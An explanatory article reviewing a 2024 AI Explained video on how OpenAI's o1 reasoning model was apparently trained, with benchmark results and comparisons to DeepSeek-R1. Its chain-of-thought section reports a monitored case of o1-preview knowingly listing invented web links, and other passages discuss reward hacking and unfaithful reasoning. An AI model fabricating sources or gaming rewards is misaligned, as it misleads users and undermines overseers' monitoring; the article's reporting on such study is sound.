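# AI Explained's September 2024 video on OpenAI's o1 as a third paradigm of model

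## The video, the model and the three paradigms

*o1 - What is Going On?* is a video essay about o1, a large language model from OpenAI. The YouTube channel AI Explained published it in September 2024, within a week of OpenAI releasing an early version of the model, o1-preview, on 12 September. A large language model is a program that produces text a word or word fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. The video's central claim is that OpenAI trained o1 to give objectively correct answers, a goal that earlier models lacked.

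The channel's presenter, who also hosts its podcast, goes by Philip in the notes to the episode *o3 - wow*. According to *Philip L*, his author page at the magazine Big Think, he also writes the newsletter Signal to Noise and runs AI Insiders, a community of more than 1,000 people who work in generative AI. Summify's *AI Explained* page, which lists the channel's videos, dates this one to 18 September 2024 and an earlier first-reaction video to 13 September. Class Central's *Understanding o1* gives the running time as 28 minutes.

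In his first-reaction video, *ChatGPT o1*, Philip had already called o1 "a fundamentally new paradigm", after spending a day on OpenAI's documents and hundreds of test questions. He said he would have doubted the label if only science and mathematics scores had improved, but scores had also risen in law and on SimpleBench, his own test of everyday reasoning. He also outlined how he thought OpenAI had done it. The model wrote out its own reasoning, and OpenAI trained it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The later video develops this explanation and gathers evidence for it. Philip reads seven research papers alongside OpenAI's posts and its researchers' tweets and recorded talks, looking for published techniques that fit the hints. The video's description links five papers, including a 2021 OpenAI paper on checking a model's answers, its 2023 successor *Let's Verify Step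 by Step*, and related work from Google DeepMind. Part of the case rests on predictions Philip made in November 2023 about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that he identifies with o1, so he has a stake in the result and admits in the video that he is "ridiculously biased" about those predictions.

### What OpenAI disclosed

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at OpenAI, explained its use in an OpenAI Forum talk on 3 October 2024 with a question he had asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2021. The question was how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold in a day if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighed 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem first, it wrote that the shop sold 203 kilograms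 in the morning and 119 in the afternoon, then gave the correct total, 322.

The gain came from the extra text, since nobody had retrained GPT-3 between the two attempts. Each step a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can multiply first and add afterwards instead of producing the total in one go. But the trick was fragile. One reason, according to Parascandolo, is that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so a model has few examples of it to learn from.

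OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that accompanied the release, a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and the model learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. Two graphs in the post show accuracy rising with train-time compute (the computation spent on training a model) and with test-time compute (the computation a trained model spends on answering a question). OpenAI also published benchmark scores and a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview.

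Two other releases gave a little more detail. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the models first learned from public web pages, scientific literature, and paywalled and specialised archives that OpenAI obtained through partnerships. In OpenAI's launch video, which VoiceTube transcribed, a researcher recalls the discovery that a model trained by reinforcement learning to generate and refine its own chains of thought could do better than one that learned from chains written by people. Philip plays this clip early in his own video and bases much of his reconstruction on it.

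In its post, OpenAI did not disclose how many training problems it used, where they came from, what earned a reward, or who or what gave the rewards. *o1: A Technical Primer*, an independent attempt to reconstruct the method, acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked. Philip's claim about correct answers is therefore an inference, though it fits the clip and the pattern of results. In OpenAI's comparison, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, on mathematics, coding and data analysis, where answers can be checked, but did not prefer it on some writing tasks.

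### The hidden chains of thought

OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them only a summary written by a model. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* includes an example in which a user asked o1-preview how many words its reply would contain. The model worked for ten seconds, showed five summarised steps, and correctly answered that there were seven words in the sentence. The user could not inspect how it had settled on that sentence. Futurism relayed reports that OpenAI was emailing people who tried to extract the reasoning and warning them that they could lose access to the model.

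OpenAI gave three reasons for the decision: user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor the chain of thought. If the chain is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answer, the company can search it for signs of problems such as an intention to manipulate the user. Training the model to keep its chain polite or compliant would undermine this monitoring, because the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore said it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain. A chain without this training may contain things the company would not want to publish, so it showed a summary instead.

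The system card reports a first trial of such monitoring. OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to read o1-preview's chains and answers and flag deception. It flagged 0.79% of roughly 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts. In about half of the flagged cases (0.38% of the total), the chain contained evidence that o1-preview was giving an answer it had marked as false. When one user asked for more references on brownies, for example, o1-preview noted in its chain that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should format plausible ones, then listed invented links in its answer without warning. The monitor was only 92% accurate on a small validation set, and OpenAI called it an open question whether chains of thought accurately reflect what a model computes. Philip had raised the same doubt in his first-reaction video, citing research from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

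In the later video Philip focuses on competitive advantage. If OpenAI improved o1 by training it on chains of thought that had led to correct answers, each of those chains is ready-made training data. A rival could ask o1 thousands of hard questions, collect the chains and train its own model on them. He raises this possibility especially for labs with little regard for terms and conditions. With only the answers, the rival would have to do the expensive work of producing successful chains itself.

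This reading is plausible, and OpenAI's own list of reasons supports it. But OpenAI did not rank the three reasons, and the monitoring argument does not depend on rivals. Monitoring requires that OpenAI can read the unaltered chains, but it does not by itself require hiding them from customers, which the commercial motive explains.

### Three objectives and one question

Philip sorts language models by what their training rewards. *The 3rd Era of AI Language Models*, in his newsletter, dates these objectives roughly: predicting the next word from 2018 to 2021; giving helpful, harmless and honest answers in 2022 and 2023; and giving objectively correct answers from 2024. The potato question shows how much these objectives can differ.

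Under the first paradigm, a model reads a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts it to give more probability to the word that actually follows. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 1.61 if the model gave the actual next word a 20% chance and about 0.22 if it gave it 80%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The model does well by predicting another question after the potato question if the source is a school worksheet, where another question probably follows, or by predicting 46 if the source is a web page where somebody gave that answer. Philip calls this paradigm "interesting, but not overly useful".

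The second paradigm turned such predictors into assistants like ChatGPT. People compare a model's replies and say which they prefer. Developers usually then train a second model on those judgements to score new replies in people's place, which Philip calls "a proxy for us". The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though in one variant an AI system supplies the feedback. A model given the potato question now earns a high score for a friendly, well-organised explanation and nothing for writing another question. If the judge didn't do the multiplication, an explanation that ended in the wrong answer, 46, could still beat a bare "322". Most judges would catch the error in a sum this easy, but few could in a competition mathematics problem, so a persuasive wrong answer there has a real chance of winning.

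The third paradigm requires a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. For the potato problem, a few lines of code can compare the model's final number with 322 and return one point if they match and none if they don't. The score does not depend on the reply's tone or its resemblance to anything on the web.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it can reward faulty reasoning. Suppose the model writes that 29 bags weigh 213 kilograms and 17 bags weigh 109. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the total is 322, so the reply earns full marks. A process reward, which scores each reasoning step with or without the final answer, would penalise both errors. Philip believed that OpenAI had graded o1's steps as well as its answers.

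He says that OpenAI layered the new objective on top of the older ones, and the system card supports this. The o1 models began with ordinary pre-training on text and inherited the company's earlier training in refusing harmful requests. Layering also makes practical sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. A system that had never learned English or arithmetic would almost never produce a sensible solution to the potato problem, so the verifier would have nothing to reward.

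Whether o1 is a new paradigm depends on what the word means. Ahmed El-Kishky, one of the OpenAI researchers in the October talk, called o1 revolutionary. The technical primer places it squarely within the existing paradigm because OpenAI still started from a pre-trained language model. In his newsletter, Philip accepts that o1 still relies on training data to predict an output, but says the training method is new. He has a good case for this narrower claim, though he goes too far in saying OpenAI trained o1 differently from all previous models. His own video discusses a 2022 paper in which researchers had already fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) using its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reached the right answer. OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale and built a flagship product around it.

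### o1-preview and o1

The video switches freely between discussing two models, o1-preview and o1. In September 2024 the public could use only o1-preview. OpenAI had the stronger model, o1, internally and published its scores on the day it released o1-preview. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024) reports that o1 arrived in ChatGPT on 5 December.

The difference matters most on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. OpenAI's appendix table gives these results:

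| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among humans | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

With one attempt per problem on the AIME, o1-preview scored about 35 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored another 30 points higher than o1-preview. o1 also did much better than o1-preview in programming, but slightly worse on MMLU. OpenAI's figures are not fully consistent. The main text of the same post gives GPT-4o 12% on the AIME, and in *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024), OpenAI later reported 79.2% for the December version of o1 and 42.0% for o1-preview, so differences of a few points mean little. On a mock version of the exam,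 the research group Epoch AI lists 31% for o1-preview on its page *o1-preview*, against 6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. These scores are lower than OpenAI's but show an equally clear gain.

OpenAI's publicity blurred the distinction between o1 and o1-preview. Its launch page, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), reported that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad and "the reasoning model" 83%. Those numbers match the table's results for 64 attempts, where 83% is o1's score. ChatGPT customers that day got o1-preview, which scored 56.7% with 64 attempts and 44.6% with one.

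Philip had pointed out the difference between o1 and o1-preview in his first-reaction video. In the later one, though, his evidence of strength and weakness often comes from different models. The two graphs of rising accuracy are for o1, which he could not test, while o1-preview made the blunders he describes on SimpleBench. A failure by o1-preview in September 2024 might have reflected a limit of the training method or merely an early version of the model, and until December nobody outside OpenAI could run the comparison that would help to show which.

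## How the video says o1 was trained

Philip describes o1's training as a loop in which OpenAI has a model write many different chains of thought for one problem, grades them automatically, fine-tunes the model on those that succeed, and repeats the process with the improved model. He uses this loop to explain why, as an OpenAI researcher says in the launch clip, a model can learn more from its own chains of thought than from human ones, even though its own are often wrong.

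The loop starts with the model generating varied attempts at the same problem. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each next word, and at a temperature of 1 the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. If it gives one word an 80% chance and another 20%, it picks the second about one time in five. Over hundreds of words, these choices lead to very different attempts.

The training loop can still work when most attempts at a hard problem fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts contain at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and about 95% for 3,000. The failures would use computation, but the model would train only on the successes. Philip calls these successes "golden data", in contrast to the random web comments in ordinary training text, and thinks they explain why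 OpenAI described the training as "highly data-efficient".

He also theorizes that OpenAI kept a reasoning chain only if the final answer and every step were correct. Checking the steps matters most when correct answers are rare. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right one time in 1,000. If a model solves a problem only that often, checking the final answer cannot separate sound solutions from lucky guesses, and fine-tuning on the guesses would teach the model to guess.

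### The papers behind the recipe

Philip assembles the loop from published research. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled many high-temperature solutions to mathematics problems and trained a verifier to predict which were correct. The verifier could then pick the most promising of several new solutions. But they labelled every solution with the right final answer as correct, including some with flawed reasoning.

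Cobbe's verifier chose between a model's solutions but didn't improve the model itself. STaR, introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, improves the model by fine-tuning it on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. Philip quotes their result that the model performed about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. STaR contains most of the recipe he describes, but it checks answers rather than reasoning steps.

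The first evidence on whether checking steps helps was mixed. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics. According to the summary in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), both led to similar final accuracy, but feedback on steps reduced faulty reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers chose many solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, because each contained a mistake that their current grader had missed.

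They used these labels to train a model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give 0.82, but if one of the ten drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08. A single bad step can therefore give a long solution a low score, as it should in mathematics.

In a test of the grader, a model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The grader picked one solution per problem, and 78.2% of its picks had the right final answer. It beat both a grader trained only on final answers and a vote for the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

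The two graders had learned from different data, so this comparison was not entirely fair. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained graders on identical solutions, using their large step grader instead of humans to label them. Feedback on steps again produced better graders.

To get these results, the researchers used the grader only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They called such training, using reinforcement learning, "a natural next step" but left it out of the study. Philip infers that OpenAI then took this step and that o1 was the result.

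### The predictions about Q*

Philip had made the same inference in November 2023, after news leaked that Q*, the rumoured OpenAI project, could solve certain mathematical problems. In a video that month he highlighted the remark about the natural next step and suggested STaR as the method for that step. He pictured Q* as an improved version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* that used far more test-time compute, and expected it to bring a large advance in narrow domains such as mathematics, but not general intelligence.

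Much of this account was right. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results on training reasoning models to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow, so OpenAI was already working along these lines when Philip made his video. The largest gains from o1 did come in mathematics and programming.

His description of test-time compute fits o1 less well. *Let's Verify Step by Step* uses more test-time compute to write a larger number of complete solutions, from which a separate grader chooses. o1 can instead use it to write one longer chain of thought, and it solved most AIME problems with a single attempt each. An OpenAI representative also told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", according to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a September 2024 article by Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the research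 institute Ai2.

### The test from DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders had little to check such theories against until 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model, and described how it was trained. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* says the field had until then lacked a seminal paper and relied on "potentially misleading blog posts".

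DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, while developing R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek asked the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers, then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic.

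DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct results and, separately, for following the format. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran computer code against prepared tests, but nobody graded the reasoning. Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

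DeepSeek decided against having a trained model grade the reasoning because its researchers had observed that such graders are prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Retraining the grader to keep up would also have required more computation and complicated the process. The objection applies to trained models that grade final answers as well as those that grade steps. But it is stronger against step grading, because a short program can check a final number, while Lightman and colleagues found no simple way to automate checking steps.

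R1-Zero's training also differs from the video's recipe in its treatment of failures. For each question, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts and compared each attempt's reward with the rest of the group. The result is called the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose two of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The format reward cancels out if every attempt follows the format.) The mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Each correct attempt then gets a score of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. Training makes the words in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these scores. Two safeguards stop the model from changing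 too much at once.

The balance shifts with the difficulty of the question:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The model learns mainly from its rare successes on hard questions, as in Philip's account, and mainly from its rare mistakes on easy ones. Philip says that "only the best outputs" reach the next round, which leaves the mistakes out. Fine-tuning on successes makes failures less likely, but only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, while DeepSeek's method pushes the model away from the mistakes it has just made.

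The formula also works only if successes are not too rare. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which was better. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. The 63% in the earlier calculation is for a thousand attempts at one problem. DeepSeek could use small groups because its starting model already solved some hard problems, with an initial AIME score of 15.6%, or two to three successes in 16 attempts.

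Philip's simpler loop appears in the training of the full R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it sampled new responses, filtered them and fine-tuned on the ones it kept, before a final round of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's article, the filtered set had about 800,000 responses, 600,000 of them on reasoning problems. R1-Zero, however, had gained its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning alone.

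R1's success would be weaker evidence of what this method can achieve alone if DeepSeek had trained it on o1's outputs. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the outside researcher Lewis Tunstall says he cannot completely rule this out. But he points to other labs' replications as evidence that pure reinforcement learning can reach very high performance.

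### The temperature guess

OpenAI did not let developers change o1's temperature from 1. Philip suggests that OpenAI had trained the model on chains of thought sampled at 1, so it worked best at that setting. DeepSeek sampled at 1 for R1-Zero and in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which fits his guess.

But a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it is less creative than his account implies. That makes it a natural choice when the aim is to adjust those probabilities. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 in R1's second stage because higher values produced incoherent text. At 0.7, a word with an 80% chance against a single rival rises to about 88%. A lab can therefore train one model at more than one temperature. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to fix the setting, such as keeping long hidden chains of thought coherent or simplifying the product.

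### Did OpenAI grade the steps?

R1-Zero shows that a lab can train a strong reasoning model without grading its steps, but not that OpenAI did so. Philip's best clue is a talk in which Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, presented the graph from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and said that its line would probably keep rising with more samples. Philip calls this "as big a hint as you're going to get". Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* provides another clue, because it places Lightman, the first author of that paper, on the o1 team. Both clues show that the team knew the technique well, but researchers often present published results that they did not use in their latest product.

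Lambert at first shared Philip's view. In September 2024 he argued that OpenAI had probably rewarded each reasoning step in training, and that o1 also compared several candidate steps while answering. By December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he favoured the two simplest of four possible explanations that the computer scientist Sasha Rush had set out in a lecture: rewarding correct final answers, and teaching the model to correct its mistakes.

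He also explained how OpenAI could have made its graph of test-time compute without search. The company could have sampled many ordinary answers, grouped them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. This removed one of his main reasons for thinking o1 compared candidate steps.

Lambert still saw some role for step feedback. He expected OpenAI to use a language model to find where some failed chains went wrong and suggest a better next step. He also thought that process rewards might have helped create early training examples, though not at scale. In his account, OpenAI would check selected steps after a failure, whereas in Philip's it checks every step of every chain it keeps.

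Later remarks by people who worked on the models are compatible with either account. OpenAI's Nat McAleese described the models as "just" language models trained with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, and attributed the gains of o3, o1's successor, to more of that training. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 before leaving OpenAI, recalls in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that the early demonstration used reinforcement learning on a fairly small model, which scored surprisingly well in mathematics. He adds that the major labs have since converged on similar methods. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's later training differed greatly from DeepSeek's, but it does not establish what OpenAI did in 2024.

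Pachocki's essay more directly describes OpenAI's approach as rewarding the outcomes of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. He writes that OpenAI understood the value of this for monitoring while developing its first reasoning models, and has "strived to maintain" the rule since o1-preview. He also says that monitoring mattered more to OpenAI than stopping rivals from training on its models' chains of thought. In 2024, OpenAI had not said which mattered more.

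This counts heavily against Philip's theory, because grading every step is a form of supervision. The 2024 release post was easier to reconcile with the theory, since a ban on training the chain for policy compliance or user preferences would still have allowed OpenAI to grade steps for mathematical correctness. But Pachocki does not say explicitly how OpenAI trained o1-preview, and the rule has had exceptions. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a safety method in which the company supervised chains of thought during fine-tuning, though not through step-by-step rewards. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of several GPT-5 models, against its own policy. Even so, OpenAI probably did not grade every step in o1's main reinforcement learning, though it may have used step feedback to prepare examples.

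Philip's underlying worry about rewarding only answers has held up better. Over many problems, such rewards discourage most bad reasoning, because errors that cancel out in one problem usually produce a wrong answer in another. But these rewards give a model no incentive to write useful reasoning if it can find the answer without it.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its final answers. They tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting each chain of thought short at successive points and measuring how much the model's answer changed. They tested whether the reasoning was complete by deleting the answer from the chain and asking another model to work it out, with and without the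 original question.

The model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less complete in 17. On some matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy rose while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where dependence and completeness both ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

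The models were small, and many of the puzzles did not require written reasoning, so the findings may not apply to o1 on a hard mathematics exam. They also do not show that a lab must grade every step. Yu and colleagues repaired much of the damage by first fine-tuning the model on a few good examples, or by adding a reward for reasoning that was complete and affected the answer. The second method kept the accuracy gains, but it rewards properties of the chain of thought itself, and OpenAI tries to avoid doing that.

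## What longer thinking fixed and what it did not

Philip gives two reasons why language models make mistakes. Some questions need more steps in a row than a model can carry out before it answers, and longer thinking fixes those mistakes. Others need facts or reasoning that the training data lacks, and he expects o1 to get these wrong however long it thinks. The first explanation has held up well. The second fits o1-preview better than later models.

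### Too many steps in a row

*o1* illustrates the first explanation with repeated squaring. Starting from 3, the results are 9, 81 and 6,561. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a second person can't speed things up by starting the next one early.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, has a similar difficulty. It passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but the number of layers limits how many can build on one another. A chain of thought gets around this limit because once the model has written 81, it can use all the layers again for the next squaring.

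The video cites *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, which turns this intuition into a theorem. Without a chain of thought, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a reasonable number of gates, even if the longest path through the circuit stays the same length as the input grows. The class excludes some simple questions, such as whether a long string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s.

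With T intermediate steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with input length. Roughly, each word it writes can record the output of one gate for use in later steps.

The theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists, not that training will find it or that it will get every step right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Longer chains therefore help most if training also makes the steps more reliable or teaches the model to catch its errors.

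Philip's other example is a block-stacking problem that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had used to show what language models could not do. The solver may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it, so the solver has to keep track of every block after every move. Noam Brown of OpenAI pointed out that o1-preview solves the problem. Philip argues that earlier models had seen plenty of text about stacking blocks and failed because the problem took too many steps.

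That same month, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview on many such problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, reports the results on PlanBench, their collection of planning problems. o1-preview solved about 98% of 600 ordinary block problems, while the best conventional language model solved about 63%. On problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only about 24%, so longer thinking had raised the limit on the number of steps but had not removed it.

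The researchers also disguised the 600 problems by replacing familiar words with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. o1-preview's score fell to about 53%. The rules and the number of moves had not changed, so the unfamiliar wording must have contributed to the drop. o1-preview still did much better than conventional models, which had solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems.

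### The librarian and the missing book

For the second explanation, Philip compares a language model to a librarian whose books are the training data. The original ChatGPT was a friendly librarian who often brought the wrong book, or the right book opened at the wrong paragraph. o1 is a librarian who has taken notes on which books, chapters and lines answered visitors' questions. This librarian still can't fetch a book the library doesn't own, and rarely admits this, bringing an irrelevant one instead. Philip leaves open whether the librarian understands any of the books.

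He adds that some subjects have plenty of books but no clear right answers, which leaves the training method with nothing to reward.

One of Philip's examples is a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a boy and his father are in an accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the changed version, the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. o1-preview still answers that the surgeon is the boy's *other* father.

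Philip presents this as evidence that training data dictates performance. That is plausible, but the problem here is hardly a lack of data, since the riddle is famous. Its usual twist seems to have overridden the plain wording of the question. In the analogy, the librarian brought a popular book on a similar subject. More data of the same kind could make this mistake more likely.

SimpleBench has many questions like this, where the hard part is noticing something ordinary. In *ChatGPT o1*, Philip quotes o1-preview's statement that dice in a cup turned upside down will land on the cup's open end. In another question, it predicts that a soldier will argue with a brigadier general in the middle of a parade, because the soldier spoke up against authority in first grade. Philip found that o1-preview usually failed because its whole approach was wrong from the start, not because it slipped in a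 calculation. A longer chain of thought does little to fix such errors if every step follows from the same misreading.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times. Random guessing would score about 17%. On the SimpleBench leaderboard, GPT-4o scores 17.8% and o1-preview 41.7%, against a human baseline of 83.7% from only nine people.

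The leaderboard also suggests that o1-preview's blunders did not happen just because the model was unfinished. The full o1 scored about 30 percentage points higher than o1-preview on the AIME, but on SimpleBench it scored 40.1% even at its high setting, slightly worse than o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic that can answer with or without extended thinking, scored 46.4% with it and 44.9% without, a difference of about three questions. For models of that period, Philip was right that more thinking did little for everyday reasoning.

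Later models narrowed the gap with people on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o3 reached 53.1%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%. By November 2026 the SimpleBench site had crossed out its claim that people outperform every tested model, which implies that some model had passed the human baseline. These models differ from o1 in size, data and how they reason, so their scores don't show which change closed the gap.

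Philip's explanation is also hard to test on such questions, because outsiders can't search the training data. He infers from a wrong answer that the relevant reasoning was missing from the data, and could just as easily infer from a right one that it was there. In the first-reaction video he admits that he could no longer say with certainty which types of SimpleBench question o1-preview would get wrong, though a theory of what reasoning the data contains should make that easier to predict.

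### Puzzles made to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the organisation ARC Prize, avoids part of this problem by keeping some of its puzzles hidden. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary between puzzles, so remembering earlier answers helps little.

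ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a test of o1-preview run within a day of its release. The model scored 21.2% on the 400 public puzzles, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21%, but took 4.2 minutes per puzzle to Claude's 0.3. On the hidden puzzles, it scored 18% to Claude's 14%. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", but was still fitting a curve to its data. In its view, OpenAI had added many worked chains of thought to the model's knowledge, and o1 would still struggle with problems that require a new kind of reasoning.

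Philip quotes this verdict and agrees with it, but the comparison with Claude understates OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on the hidden ones. o1-preview more than doubled the first score and more than tripled the second.

Three months later, ARC Prize changed its mind about what the o-series could do. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize describes o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. It argues that a conventional model retrieves a stored procedure and applies it, whereas o3 can combine several into a new one while answering.

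OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. That set didn't include the hidden puzzles, but the model had practised the format and may have learned common types of rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers the o3 that OpenAI later released, which had no such direct training. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, the latter still far above o1-preview's 18%. It also had less computation available and extra tuning for chat, so the drop from the earlier version's score doesn't measure the effect of practice alone.

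On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the same model scored under 3%, which seemed to support Philip and ARC Prize's original verdict. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how much had changed by November 2026:

| Model | Tested | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | – | – |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computation | – | – |
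| o3, released version (medium) | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

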